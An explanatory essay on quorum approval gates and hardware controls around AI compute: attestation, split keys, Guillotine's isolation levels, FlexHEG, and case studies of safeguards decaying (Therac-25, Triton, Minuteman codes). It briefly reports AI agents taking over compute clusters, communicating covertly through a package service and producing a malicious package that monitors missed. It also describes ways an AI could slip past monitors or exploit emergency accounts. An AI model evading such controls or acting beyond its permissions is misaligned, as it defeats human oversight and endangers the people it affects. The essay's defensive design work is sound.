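Guards work well against outsiders, but guarding the gate's site is of little use unless the key server can verify that the gate is running there. According to the Ritual essay, Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control. But an ordinary attestation report doesn't show where the machine is, so someone could run Google's published firmware on a home server and get a TDX report that looks just like one from Google's data centre.

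Rezabek and colleagues address this by linking the TEE's report to a statement from a separate security chip that the cloud provider has certified. Their protocol is designed to show that both come from the same physical machine. They trust the data centre because they expect that a provider attacking its own hardware would lose more in reputation than it could gain. That assumption is plausible for ordinary business data but weaker for a switch that can disconnect a country, since a foreign state might offer a technician a large bribe or order the provider to cooperate.

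An alliance also called Proof of Cloud plans a public register of chips and their locations. According to the Ritual essay, only the first level is in operation, and it relies on people inspecting each machine in person. Such inspections would be far too slow for a large cloud company but are feasible for 40 providers with one or two gates each.

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a simpler scheme, which uses the unique chip identifier in each machine's attestation evidence. An organisation signs a certificate for the identifier of each machine it looks after, and the key server releases a key only if the identifier in the chip maker's evidence matches the one in the organisation's certificate. This stops an attacker from using the server in the garage, because the maker's certificates tie a stolen attestation key to the chip it came from, and that chip isn't on the organisation's list.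 The organisation can also remove a machine from the list without waiting for the manufacturer.

In tests, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds, while Sakurai cites 300 to 550 milliseconds for evidence from a separate security chip. The difference hardly matters for a gate that waits minutes for three officials. TEE Anchor's more important advantage is that it works with Intel, AMD and Arm designs. Intel's similar scheme covers only Intel chips, and AMD's is in principle meant for cloud companies.

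TEE Anchor does not protect against an attack on a listed machine. Sakurai assumes that the organisation guards its machines, and excludes software flaws on the grounds that attestation reveals the known ones and unknown ones defeat any TEE. That reasoning does not cover Shen and Qin's attack, which is known but can be concealed by a forged report. If an AI system takes over the host of a listed first-generation AMD server, it can steal that chip's secret without anyone visiting the building, and the organisation's certificate will back the forged report.

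Certifying a new machine should also take several officials' approval, since one person could otherwise add an attacker's server to the list.

### Spreading the key over different makers' chips

The command key can be split among several machines. Five machines could each hold a share and check the officials' approvals independently, and the line equipment would act only on a threshold signature from three of them. The machines should create their shares jointly, so that no key server ever holds the whole key. The Ritual essay explains why copying a secret is worse. Running the same check at several operators makes a wrong result easier to notice, but each extra operator that holds the whole secret is another place it can leak from.

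If all five machines use the same maker's chips, one flaw may expose all five shares, so no maker should supply more than two. Two Intel servers, two AMD servers and one device of a third kind would meet this rule. The third kind is difficult to choose. Arm's design had no production hardware when Sakurai tested TEE Anchor. Nvidia's protection is for graphics processors, and Chuang and colleagues presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. A hardware security module is probably the best candidate.

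Suppose that each of the three kinds has a probability p = 0.1 of a serious break in a given year, independently of the others. With only one kind, an attacker has a 10% chance of getting a quorum of shares. With the shares split two, two and one, the attacker needs breaks in at least two kinds, and the chance is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.028,

or 2.8%. Independence is again too generous. TEE.fail and DDRop both affected Intel and AMD, whose server chips encrypt memory in similar ways. If there is also a 2% chance of a break that covers both makers, the total rises to about 4.7%. That is still less than half the risk of relying on one maker. Different chips also don't help if all five machines run the same gate program and it has a fault.

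Spreading the shares also affects availability. When researchers publish a serious flaw in AMD's chips, the operators may have to take both AMD servers out of service until a patch arrives. The other three machines are just enough for a quorum, so one failed power supply would block every large cut. A sixth machine, of the third kind, would leave one spare machine during such an outage, and a break in any one kind would still expose only two shares.

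## Placing the gate around the AI's own computers

Some effects, such as those of the malicious package in Anthropic's tests, have no actuator that anyone could have gated in advance. But every order, email and line of code from an AI system starts as output from the processors that run it, and those processors are in far fewer places than the things the system can affect. A gate around the processors could therefore cover effects that nobody has thought of.

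### Guillotine's ports

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) describes such a gate, designed on the assumption that the AI model inside may be malicious. The gate is a hypervisor that runs on its own processor cores, separate from those that run the model. An ordinary hypervisor shares cores with the programs it supervises, so a program can learn about it from small differences in timing. In Guillotine, no wiring connects the model's cores to the hypervisor's memory, but the hypervisor can pause the model, read its memory, run it one instruction at a time or cut its power.

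The model can reach the outside only through *ports*. Each port is a permission to use one device, such as a network card. Sending a message takes four steps.

1. The model writes a request in a small area of memory that it shares with the supervisor.
2. The model signals a supervisor core. A filter limits these signals so that the model can't swamp the supervisor.
3. The supervisor examines the request and, if it is acceptable, operates the device itself.
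4. The supervisor puts the result in the shared memory and signals the model.

This is complete mediation at the AI system's exits instead of at the switch's entrances. It may be slow because the supervisor has to relay every request to the graphics processors, which do most of a model's computing and are also behind ports. Mickens and colleagues give no measurements of the delay.

They also leave open how the supervisor recognises a harmful request. A "misbehavior detector" does this, perhaps by filtering the model's outputs or examining its internal state while it computes an answer. The detector is part of the trusted computing base, so if it mistakes a harmful message for a safe one, the message goes out even if every port works correctly.

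A Guillotine system identifies itself on the network and refuses connections from other Guillotine systems, to stop models from improving one another. This would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from communicating, because they left messages on a package service that all of them could reach.

### Six levels of isolation

| Level | What happens | What it takes to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The model uses its ports under normal supervision | – |
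| Probation | The supervisor restricts some inputs or outputs, or records more | A vote |
| Severed | The model loses all its ports but stays switched on, so that people can examine it | A vote |
| Offline | All cores lose power, and machinery unplugs the network and power cables | A vote and reconnection |
| Decapitation | Machinery damages the cables | A vote and new cables |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the computers | Nothing can restore them |

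Unlike the five officials, who approve each large cut, the administrators who vote on these levels don't approve individual actions. Between votes, only the detector checks each message. A designer could combine the two methods by having the supervisor hold any order for a large cut until three officials have signed it, but the supervisor would have to recognise the order even if the model disguised it as a bug fix.

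The supervisor and the administrators' console also exchange regular signals, called *heartbeats*. If either stops receiving them, the system goes offline, so a crashed console can't leave the model running unsupervised. Heartbeats don't rule out tampering, because a compromised supervisor could keep sending them. Failing closed is also more disruptive here than at the switch, where the network-defence service can still disconnect a dozen infected laptops if the gate fails. If Guillotine loses its heartbeat, the whole service stops, possibly in the middle of an attack.

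### Five votes to loosen, three to tighten

Guillotine has seven administrators. At least five must agree to move the system to a less restrictive isolation level, but three are enough to move it to a more restrictive one. Any three can therefore tighten the isolation and keep it tight, because the other four are too few to loosen it.

| Corrupt administrators | What they can do together | What the honest ones can still do |
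|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Nothing | Tighten and loosen |
| 3 or 4 | Tighten, and block any loosening | Tighten |
| 5 or more | Tighten, loosen, and block any tightening by vote | Nothing |

An attacker who corrupts three administrators can shut down the network-defence service before spreading an infection. The attacker could also extort the operator by threatening to burn down a data centre, because Mickens and colleagues apply the same threshold to every tightening, including immolation. It would be safer to let three administrators take the system offline, which is reversible, and to require five for the two levels that damage equipment.

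With control of five administrators, the attacker can return a dangerous model to normal running, and the two honest administrators can't reverse this. The supervisor may tighten the isolation level by itself after a new alarm, but the five can loosen it again. The console also loads the supervisor's software, so replacing that software should take five votes as well. Otherwise one administrator could install a supervisor that lets everything through, without changing the isolation level.

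If an attacker has a 5% chance of corrupting each administrator, independently of the others, the chance of getting at least the three needed to tighten is about one in 270, and the chance of getting at least the five needed to loosen is about one in 166,000. Mickens and colleagues intend this bias towards safety. Absences show the same bias. If each administrator is reachable nine times out of ten, enough are available to tighten 99.98% of the time, but enough to loosen only 97.4% of the time.

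Loosening takes five of the seven administrators and tightening takes three. Because five plus three is more than seven, any group that can loosen shares at least one member with any group that can tighten, so the two can't issue opposite orders unless somebody votes both ways. If a single administrator could tighten, one honest administrator could stop the model even if the other six were dishonest, but any one of the seven could also shut down the service on a whim.

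### A guarantee processor beside every AI chip

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, put the gate at the individual chip. In their FlexHEG design, a tamper-proof enclosure holds the AI chip and a *guarantee processor*, which checks whether the chip's work follows a set of rules. Its main purpose is to let states that distrust each other verify each other's promises about AI development without revealing their models.

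*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the version closest to a gate on an actuator. All data and instructions going into or out of the AI chip pass through an *interlock*, which the guarantee processor controls. The interlock can treat the AI chip as a black box and encrypt outgoing data so that only approved devices can read it.

An interlock closer to the chip's core has to handle more data. For an Nvidia H100, Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic with the chip's own memory would take the equivalent of 11% of its computing power, compared with 3% for traffic with neighbouring chips and 0.5% for traffic towards the wider network. They favour putting the interlock in the network card, partly because a data centre can replace the card without redesigning the AI chip. A network card doesn't handle traffic between chips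 in the same server. This is a bigger problem for checking how a company trains its models than for a gate on effects, because an output normally has to leave the server to do anything. The designer must still close the server's other exits, such as the separate controller that operators use to manage it remotely.

The enclosure has to keep probes out while letting up to 1,200 watts of heat escape from each chip. A conductive mesh in its walls can detect a breach, and a battery can keep the sensors running when the power is off. If the sensors detect a breach, the enclosure can erase the chip's keys or destroy the chip with a surge of voltage. An enclosure that holds many chips is easier to design, but nobody should open it for repairs, so it needs spare chips. Petrie and Aarne found four products with the highest rating under the American standard for such enclosures, and think a state could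 probably defeat even the best enclosures available today.

### Who sets the rules

The rules could come from the chip's owner, a regulator or a quorum of states. With a quorum, the guarantee processor accepts new rules only if k of n parties sign them. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring a large majority to replace the whole system and a smaller one to adjust a number within a fixed range. An update can also change who may approve later updates. Such changes must require the highest threshold, or the smaller majority could rewrite the list of approvers and then approve anything.

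An operator who dislikes a new rule might not install it. To prevent this, the guarantee processor can block the chip unless it regularly receives a licence that names the oldest acceptable version of the rules. If licences last three months, an operator can ignore a new rule for up to three months.

One possible rule would require several states to approve any training run above a certain amount of computing. Enforcing it means counting operations across many chips. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, the first would add the second's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000 instead of 3,000, because it would count its own operations twice. Each interlock therefore keeps a separate count for every chip that contributed and attaches the list of counts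 to the data it sends. For a million chips, the list takes about 30 megabytes.

A developer could still try to split a forbidden run into several permitted ones, as an AI system might split a payment. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne propose delaying outside data, which might contain a half-trained model, unless an auditor has checked it. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a delay of three months, they estimate that reaching 10²⁷ operations by repeated restarts would take at least 30 months.

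### Thousands of small gates

Concentrating enforcement in one guarantee processor makes it easier to protect but creates a single point of failure, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, instead proposes spreading thousands of tiny security blocks through the AI chip. Each block performs some small but essential part of the chip's work, such as directing data left or right, and stops when its allowance runs out. To renew the allowance, the block issues a random number and waits for a licence signed for that number. Anyone who wants to use a locked chip has to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the work they do. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100.

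Petrie recommends that several independent parties jointly hold the signing key. The matching public key is wired into the chips, which prevents misconfiguration but also means nobody can replace it. If enough former officials keep their shares of the signing key, they can keep licensing those chips for as long as the chips last. Petrie also suggests using a different key for each batch, which would limit the damage to one batch.

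This is a slow off-switch, not a check on outputs. Petrie proposes licences that last for days, so that a broken network connection doesn't stop legitimate work. OpenAI's agents took control of several clusters at Hugging Face within hours, so a quorum that refused to renew the licence would have stopped them only after the damage was done.

### Cost, time and what exists

Petrie and Aarne think an outside group could develop a working FlexHEG for $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for the enclosure, the guarantee processor, the record of computations and the automatic checks add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining the parts. If integration with existing hardware proves easy, deployment could follow within two to four years. If chip makers have to build the system into new chips, those chips would displace older ones in frontier development 3.7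 to 7.9 years after the chip makers start. Their goal was large-scale deployment by 2027, which only the fastest of these schedules could meet.

The software is the least certain part. The guarantee processor would have to record what thousands of chips compute together, confirm the record is true, and decide automatically whether the work follows the rules. Petrie and Aarne say this needs significant research. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant of FlexHEG is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be.

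Neither team has demonstrated its design in a data centre. Mickens and colleagues report no working system, and the FlexHEG prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention uses measurements of power consumption. NVIDIA (2026) has since announced a related product, a safety platform for AI agents that includes Sentry, a watchdog running on a separate network processor. According to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026), this processor sits on the path between an agent and its AI model, and can quarantine and stop an agent that tries to cross its software boundary. Sentry is part of a reference design, a plan for others to build from, and needs supported hardware. Like Guillotine, it keeps the supervisor on separate hardware. To turn it into a quorum gate, an organisation would at least have to require several people to sign any change to Sentry's policies.

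AMD is working on something like the enclosure. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* describes reprogrammable chips with a layer of sensors bonded to the back, which keep the chip from starting if someone tampers with or removes the layer. These chips might suit a guarantee processor, but samples are not due until the second half of 2027, and AMD itself says the chips are not tamper-proof.

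RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that operators could already protect whole buildings with proven technology, including links that physically carry data in only one direction. It recommends starting work on detailed designs and prototypes. Such a building would have limited connections and fixed software, which would be awkward for a network-defence service that needs fresh reports from 40 providers.

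### More output than anyone can read

Off-the-shelf equipment could handle the data leaving an AI data centre, so volume is not the main obstacle to gating it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) estimates that a cluster of 100,000 graphics processors, producing 200 million tokens (fragments of words) per second, sends out about 40 gigabytes per second. A single H100 processor's link towards the network can carry three times that. The paper proposes recording this traffic rather than blocking it.

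People could not read every output. At five tokens per second each, it would take about 40 million readers to keep up. A program therefore has to choose which outputs the approvers see, and it will make mistakes, as Anthropic's new monitors did when they missed the malicious package.

Even a perfect reader could not always tell whether a computation serves a harmful purpose. Petrie and colleagues describe a model that searches a computer system for security flaws. The computation is the same whether the person who asked for it wants to repair the flaws or exploit them, so the guarantee processor has no basis for deciding whether to allow it. A permitted output can also start a program on somebody else's machine, and that program's later actions don't pass through the gate. Cutting an agent off from its model, as Sentry can, prevents new decisions but doesn't stop a program that is already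 running elsewhere.

### Copies on ungated machines

A gate around the AI system's computers stops working once a copy of the model runs somewhere else, while a gate at the switch works no matter which computer sends the order. There will be plenty of other places to run a copy. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that older chips would stay in use for years with few or no guarantees.

Encrypting the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, makes copying harder. The software company OPAQUE has released a standard under which a server receives the decryption key only after attestation shows that it meets the developer's conditions. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports that OPAQUE ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. However, an attacker with a stolen attestation key can obtain the decryption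 key and run the copied weights anywhere. The standard also can't restrict models whose weights are already public.

For everyone else, the law has to require the gate. Mickens and colleagues want regulators to make the most dangerous models run on Guillotine-style systems and have inspectors check the enclosures and kill switches in person. Since the gate makes a model more expensive to run, they also suggest reducing the legal liability of companies that use it.

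A state can't be compelled in this way, because one that makes its own chips can go back to making them without guarantee processors. Petrie and colleagues have a simple model of when it would choose not to. The agreement holds if a state that breaks it has at most a 75% chance of winning the AI race, if racing carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and if winning is worth no more than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power. Counting defeat and catastrophe as worth nothing, breaking the agreement at those limits is worth

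0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01

times as much as keeping it, which is almost exactly break-even. A government that put the risk of catastrophe at 2% instead of 10% would gain about 10% by leaving.

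## How gates stop binding once in service

A gate can stop protecting anything without anyone deciding to abandon it. A new model of the equipment may lack it, or a technician may switch it off to finish a repair and forget to switch it back on. A gate on rare actions is seldom used, so its owner may not notice the loss for years.

### Interlocks that a new design left out

The Therac-25 was a machine that treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays. Producing X-rays took an electron beam about a hundred times as strong, which was safe only if a turntable had moved the right equipment into the beam's path. Earlier machines had hardware *interlocks*, which kept the beam off when something was out of place. The manufacturer, AECL, decided not to duplicate all of these in the Therac-25 and relied more on software (Leveson and Turner, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, 1993).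 Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal.

In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. The operator finished the correction within the eight seconds the machine needed to set its magnets, and part of the software did not register it. The turntable moved to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings. The machine then stopped, displayed "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the patient had received too little radiation, so the operator pressed the key to proceed. The prescribed dose was 180 rads, and later simulations put the actual dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads. The patient died five months later. Three weeks after the first accident, the same software error gave another patient at the clinic a fatal overdose.

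The older Therac-20 contained the same programming error. At the University of Chicago, its fuses blew whenever a new class of students made unusual corrections at the keyboard, because the protective interlock circuits would not let the beam turn on. The interlocks had been preventing overdoses, but until a physicist investigated after the Tyler accidents, the staff knew only that the fuses kept blowing. Years without an accident can then make the software look reliable and the interlocks unnecessary.

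AECL's calculations added to the false confidence. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, but left out programming errors. After an overdose in 1985, the company blamed a faulty switch, modified it, and claimed the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. Staff at another hospital later cited this claim as a reason they had not suspected an overdose. Operators had also learned to ignore warnings, since one clinic had about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days and operators could continue by pressing a single key. When a Canadian regulator asked for such faults to require a full reset, AECL only reduced the permitted retries from five to three.

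American regulators eventually concluded that software alone could not keep the Therac-25 safe. The repairs included an independent sensor for the turntable and a hardware circuit that shuts off the beam after one excessive pulse. Leveson and Turner advise engineers to keep standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control, and to record the reasons for design decisions so that later changes do not undo them by accident. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, found that thirty years later software still often replaced hardware safeguards or controlled those that remained.

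The same could happen when a provider replaces the network-defence switch. The new model might check officials' signatures in its central management program instead of in the switch itself. Its specification would still list "quorum approval", but a command typed at the switch's console would no longer need signatures. If the old switch had no refused orders on record in five years, the engineers might well consider its check redundant. They should keep the check in the switch unless somebody can name what else would stop each command it covers.

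### A safety controller that attackers could reach

Chemical plants normally have a control system, which runs the plant from day to day, and a separate *safety controller*, which shuts it down if, for example, the pressure gets too high. MITRE's *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) describes how attackers used malicious software called Triton against the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant in August 2017. According to Giles (2019), the software let them take over these controllers, which are the last line of defence against life-threatening disasters. OT Security Notes (2026) reports that the security company FireEye attributed Triton to a Russian government research institute.

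Control Engineering's *Advice from the Triton cybersecurity incident* reports industry experts' view that human errors made the attack possible but the safety controller shut down the plant as designed. Some of them work for the controller's manufacturer, which has an interest in saying so. The shutdown protected the plant, but nobody should count on it happening again, because an attacker who can reprogram a safety controller may be able to prevent it.

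The controller was triple-redundant, with three processors doing the same work so that two could outvote one that failed. This protects against a broken part but not against somebody who can change the program all three run, because that person controls all three votes. A quorum of machines is therefore only as strong as the rule for changing their software.

Industrial standards such as IEC 61511 call for safety functions to be independent of ordinary control. The second barrier adds little if one cause can defeat both, which is also true of a nuclear weapon's two strong links. An intruder who can reach both systems can raise the pressure and disable the shutdown.

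Owners still connect the two systems, because engineers want to see the safety controller's readings and adjust it from their desks. A one-way data link would let them see the readings without giving anyone access to the controller. OT Security Notes recommends isolating safety networks from process control and limiting who can program the safety controllers. For the switch, this means the network-defence service may read the gate's records but has no connection to the port engineers use to reprogram the gate.

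### Guards that get in the way of the work

Factory machines have guards such as fences and doors that stop the machine when they open. *Bypassing and Defeating Protective Devices of Machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006), a German study, collected 940 questionnaires, mainly from safety inspectors and engineers. On average, respondents estimated that people had permanently defeated 14% of protective devices in metalworking companies and temporarily defeated another 23%.

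The accident insurers' association, DGUV, repeated the survey with 839 people between 2020 and 2022. *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* estimates that safeguards are defeated on 27% of machines, permanently on 10% and temporarily on 17%. This is lower than the earlier estimate, but the new survey covered many more industries, and the figure for wood and metal companies alone was almost 40%. Of the respondents, 57% thought that the practice had become rarer. Both surveys relied on estimates rather than counts of machines, and the later one recruited people partly through social media, so neither gives a precise rate, but both indicate that defeating a safeguard is ordinary behaviour.

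People defeat guards mainly because the guards interfere with some tasks. In the later survey, 63% of respondents named troubleshooting as a task for which people most often defeat safeguards, 52% named setting up the machine and 51% named repairs. These tasks often require somebody to watch the machine closely while it moves. Lüken and colleagues found that some machines could not run in certain modes, and some maintenance was impossible, unless somebody defeated the guard. Operators also rated the danger of defeating guards much lower than inspectors did.

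Managers often know about defeated safeguards. Half of the later respondents said a superior had known of one, and a fifth had seen the manufacturer's own staff defeat one. Where managers tolerated the practice, people had defeated safeguards on 33% of machines, compared with 23% elsewhere, and the accident rate was twice as high. This doesn't prove that tolerance causes accidents, since careless companies probably differ in other ways too. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) cites an estimate of about 10,000 injuries a year from defeated guards.

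KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) argues that the key is to reduce the incentive to bypass safeguards. For the network switch, a designer can start by asking which legitimate tasks the gate will obstruct. Suppose a technician has to replace a part at three in the morning, which will briefly disconnect 1,500 customers. If three officials have to be woken to approve the work, the provider will soon ask for a setting that turns the gate off during maintenance, and eventually somebody will forget to turn the gate back on. A better design lets the officials approve planned work the day before, only for named lines and hours.

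The provider should also test whether the gate is on. Every night, a test program could send the switch an unsigned order to disconnect a thousand dummy lines, and raise an alarm if the switch carries it out. The provider would then find out within a day if someone had switched the gate off, whereas a yearly inspection would take six months on average to reveal it.

### The missile locks and the eight zeros

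A lock can also stay in place and work while everybody knows the combination. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, wrote in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004) that the Strategic Air Command had quietly set the locks on these missiles to 00000000. Crews following the launch checklist had to check that no digit other than zero had been dialled. According to Blair, the command worried less about an unauthorised launch than about the locks interfering with an ordered one. Robert McNamara, who had insisted on the locks as Secretary of Defense, was outraged when he learned of this decades later.

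The Air Force denies that anyone ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile, and Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports that the military told Congress the same.

Blair (2015) replied with the Air Force's own documents. A June 1973 technical manual gives 00000000 as the normal setting of the code switches. Its launch checklist has the crew turn a switch to enable the missiles but contains no step for entering a code. The March 1978 manual adds that step. Blair also quoted the command's official history for 1977, which describes a plan to remove the enabling code from the launch centres and install panels that need a code sent with the launch order.

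The "normal" setting might have been only a resting position, so that line of the manual does not settle which digits enabled the missiles. The missing step in the checklist is stronger evidence for Blair's claim. The official history matters more than either, because it acknowledges that the launch centres held the enabling code and could launch independently. The lock therefore did not stop a crew from launching without an order, whatever the digits were.

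The 1977 change was made partly to save money. The command wanted fewer crews, which meant more frequent shifts, so it decided to let one of the two officers sleep on duty. That weakened the two-person rule, and a code held elsewhere was meant to compensate. Blair says that crews had long been sleeping on duty in breach of the rule, and that the Air Force had knowingly tolerated it.

The officials' quorum could decay in a similar way. If approvals take too long, the five might leave their signing devices in a drawer in the operations room, with the PINs on labels. Whoever is on shift could then make a large cut alone. An auditor who examined only the switch would find nothing wrong, because every signature would be valid and the switch would still check all of them.

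### Updates, lost keys and emergency accounts

Somebody has to maintain the gate, and anyone who can change it can cause the effect it guards. Each administrative procedure can therefore be used to cut the connection, so each needs its own quorum. The table lists suggested rules for the switch with five officials.

| Procedure | How it could lead to a large cut | Who should have to agree |
|---|---|---|
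| Installing new gate software | The release omits the signature check | Three officials, after an independent review |
| Restoring a backup | An old list of approvers or order number returns | Three officials |
| Replacing a lost key | An attacker's device takes an official's place | Three of the other four officials, who meet the owner in person |
| Changing the approvers or the threshold | Three accomplices join the list | Four officials, followed by a week's delay |
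| Using an emergency account | The account skips the gate | Two people from different organisations, and only to reconnect customers or pause the service |

Lost keys may be the weakest point, because replacing them is routine. If each official needs a new device every three years, the organisation will replace about 17 keys in a decade, and it may not make a single large cut in that time. If a help desk handles the replacements and one employee can register a new phone for an official, an attacker who deceives that employee three times has a quorum, so only one person's consent protects the switch. Notifying the old device and waiting a day before activating the new one would give the real owner a chance to object.

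Changes to the list of approvers need a higher threshold than the cut itself, as in FlexHEG. Otherwise, three corrupt officials could remove the two who might raise the alarm. Four officials are harder to gather than three, but nobody needs to change the list within the hour. The rule also needs an exception for when two officials resign or die together, since the remaining three could never reach four. Those three could fill the vacancies after giving public notice and waiting a month.

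An emergency account is for use when the gate itself breaks. Organisations often give it full power because nobody knows what the emergency will be, but it then becomes a forgotten credential that an AI system might find. The account can be more limited. If the gate fails closed, the most urgent need may be to reconnect a hospital, and an account that can only reconnect lines cannot make a large cut. It can still do harm by reconnecting infected machines, so each use should trigger an alarm and the account should expire after an hour.

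### When the quorum takes an hour

Urgency is the most defensible reason for bypassing a gate. Suppose the service discovers an infection on 2,000 machines, and the number doubles every ten minutes. Gathering three officials takes an hour on average. If each official who hasn't yet answered has the same chance of answering in any given minute, the first will answer after about 15 minutes on average and the second after about 34.

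| Rule | Time until the service can act | Infected machines by then |
|---|---|---|
| Advance approval | None | 2,000 |
| Go ahead if nobody answers within 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 4,000 |
| One official | 15 minutes | 5,800 |
| Two officials | 34 minutes | 22,000 |
| Three officials | 60 minutes | 128,000 |

When the full quorum is required, the gate fails closed until the third official answers. If the infection is real, 126,000 machines are lost during that hour of delay. But the delay also keeps thousands of customers from being disconnected needlessly if the service has mistaken a rush for concert tickets for an attack.

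Failing open means letting the action through when approvals don't arrive. It looks much better in the table, but it rewards anyone who can keep the officials from answering. An attacker could jam their phones, and an AI system could wait until four in the morning to request a cut. The gate would then only delay the action by ten minutes when someone is trying to defeat it.

Adding a veto helps only if the people who hold it are reachable. *Mad Fiction* (Blair, 2014) describes a veto rule for Minuteman missiles. Five crews of two control a squadron of 50 missiles. If a single crew votes to launch, the squadron launches after a delay of at least 30 minutes, unless another surviving crew vetoes it. The rule treats silence from the other four crews as consent, which makes sense if an enemy has destroyed them, but for the switch, silence is more likely to mean that five people are asleep.

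Advance approval is the fastest option and can be fairly safe if it is narrow. The officials could sign a standing order each morning that lets the service isolate up to 5,000 machines for two hours, but none at a hospital or a water company. The switch must check every limit itself. It can count machines, compare addresses with a protected list and reconnect the lines when the time is up, but it cannot determine whether a machine is infected. In the example, an allowance of 5,000 is enough if the service acts within about 13 minutes, and the officials then have two hours to decide on anything larger. The service must not be able to renew the isolation by itself, because repeated renewals could extend it to a month.

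The label "reversible" should also be applied carefully. The switch can restore a line in seconds, but that doesn't undo the harm if someone couldn't call an ambulance while the line was down. The protected list should therefore cover anyone for whom two hours without a connection could be dangerous, including people with medical alarms at home.

Standing approvals tend to outlive their purpose. President Eisenhower gave some senior commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons under certain conditions. According to Blair, Kennedy's advisers wanted to end the practice, but Kennedy neither issued new letters nor revoked the old ones, and the general in charge of the strategic forces believed he still had the authority. *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) describes a related danger today. A president who orders a limited strike might also release a code that unlocks all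 the remaining missiles, in case communications fail later. If the fighting then stops, crews still have the means to launch. Changing the codes often takes a full day at a missile base and can take days or weeks for submarines at sea. An approval for the switch should therefore expire automatically each night, so that withdrawing it doesn't depend on a message getting through.

A fourth option is to require fewer people to stop the service than to let it act, as Guillotine does for its isolation levels. One official could pause all further disconnections for 15 minutes, and two could extend the pause. This limits the damage from a false alarm, though a single corrupt official could use the pause to help an infection spread. Leveson recommends making safe states easy to enter and unsafe ones hard to enter. The switch's safe state depends on the machine. An infected laptop is safest disconnected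 and a hospital is usually safest connected, so reconnecting a hospital should take one official, while reconnecting thousands of infected laptops should take three.

The best combination for this example is probably a daily standing order with tight limits, a pause that one official can trigger, and the full quorum for everything else. The provider should also put the officials on a rota to cut the time needed for a full vote from an hour to 20 minutes. That would reduce the number of machines infected by the time of the vote from 128,000 to 8,000 without weakening the gate.

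### Always and never

Nuclear forces face an extreme form of this conflict. Political leaders want the weapons always to work when ordered and never to work otherwise. Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, and *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* concludes that leaders have asked the military to do the impossible. Blair and colleagues likewise argue that no system can offer both the flexibility needed in war and complete protection against unauthorised launch.

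In practice, an organisation is likely to favour "always", partly because it is easier to measure. Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) reports that the US Strategic Command estimates the probability that crews will receive a valid order and carry out every step needed to commit a weapon. Drills can reveal a slow crew, but they rarely reveal how a crew would behave if somebody tried to launch without an order. Similarly, the provider's managers will receive a report on every customer that stayed infected for an hour longer because of the gate, but no report on the attacks that the gate deterred. Testing the officials with orders they ought to refuse would give the managers at least some figures for "never".

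Time pressure makes both kinds of error more likely. Carnegie Endowment (2019) considers how a president warned of an incoming attack might fail to respond to a real one or launch in response to a false alarm. It argues that believing the only options are to launch immediately or do nothing increases the risk of both errors, and it proposes a third option. The two-hour isolation gives the network a similar third option. It is easier to defend than any option a president has, because most lines can be restored but a missile cannot be recalled.

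Blair and colleagues would rely less on limited nuclear strikes, so that fewer situations demand quick decisions about further strikes. A network's owners can also reduce the need for quick decisions by dividing the network into sections that an infection cannot easily spread between. If the number of infected machines doubled every hour instead of every ten minutes, an hour's wait for three officials would leave 4,000 machines infected, and there would be little reason to weaken the gate.

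### Who holds the keys

Under a k-of-n rule, k people are needed to approve an action and n − k + 1 to block it. A 3-of-5 rule requires three people for either, while a 4-of-5 rule requires four to approve but only two to block. A higher threshold therefore makes it harder to buy a cut but easier to buy inaction, which is all that an attacker who has planted an infection needs.

No institution should be able to approve or block a cut alone, so each must hold fewer seats than the number of votes needed to do either. The limit is two seats under a 3 of 5 rule and one seat under a 4 of 5 rule, where two officials can block a cut. Under 3 of 5, the officials might include two from the government's security agency, two from the internet providers and one from the hospitals. Any two of these institutions could still collude to approve a cut, while it would take three if each official came from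 a different institution.

Coercion can reach key holders at several institutions at once. A criminal might threaten the officials' families, and a government can order everyone within its borders to sign. Key holders in different cities are harder to threaten at the same time. A second PIN that looks normal but makes the signature fail would let a frightened official appear to comply, unless the attacker waits to see whether the network is disconnected. Key holders abroad would be harder for the government to compel, but few countries would let foreigners vote on disconnecting their networks.

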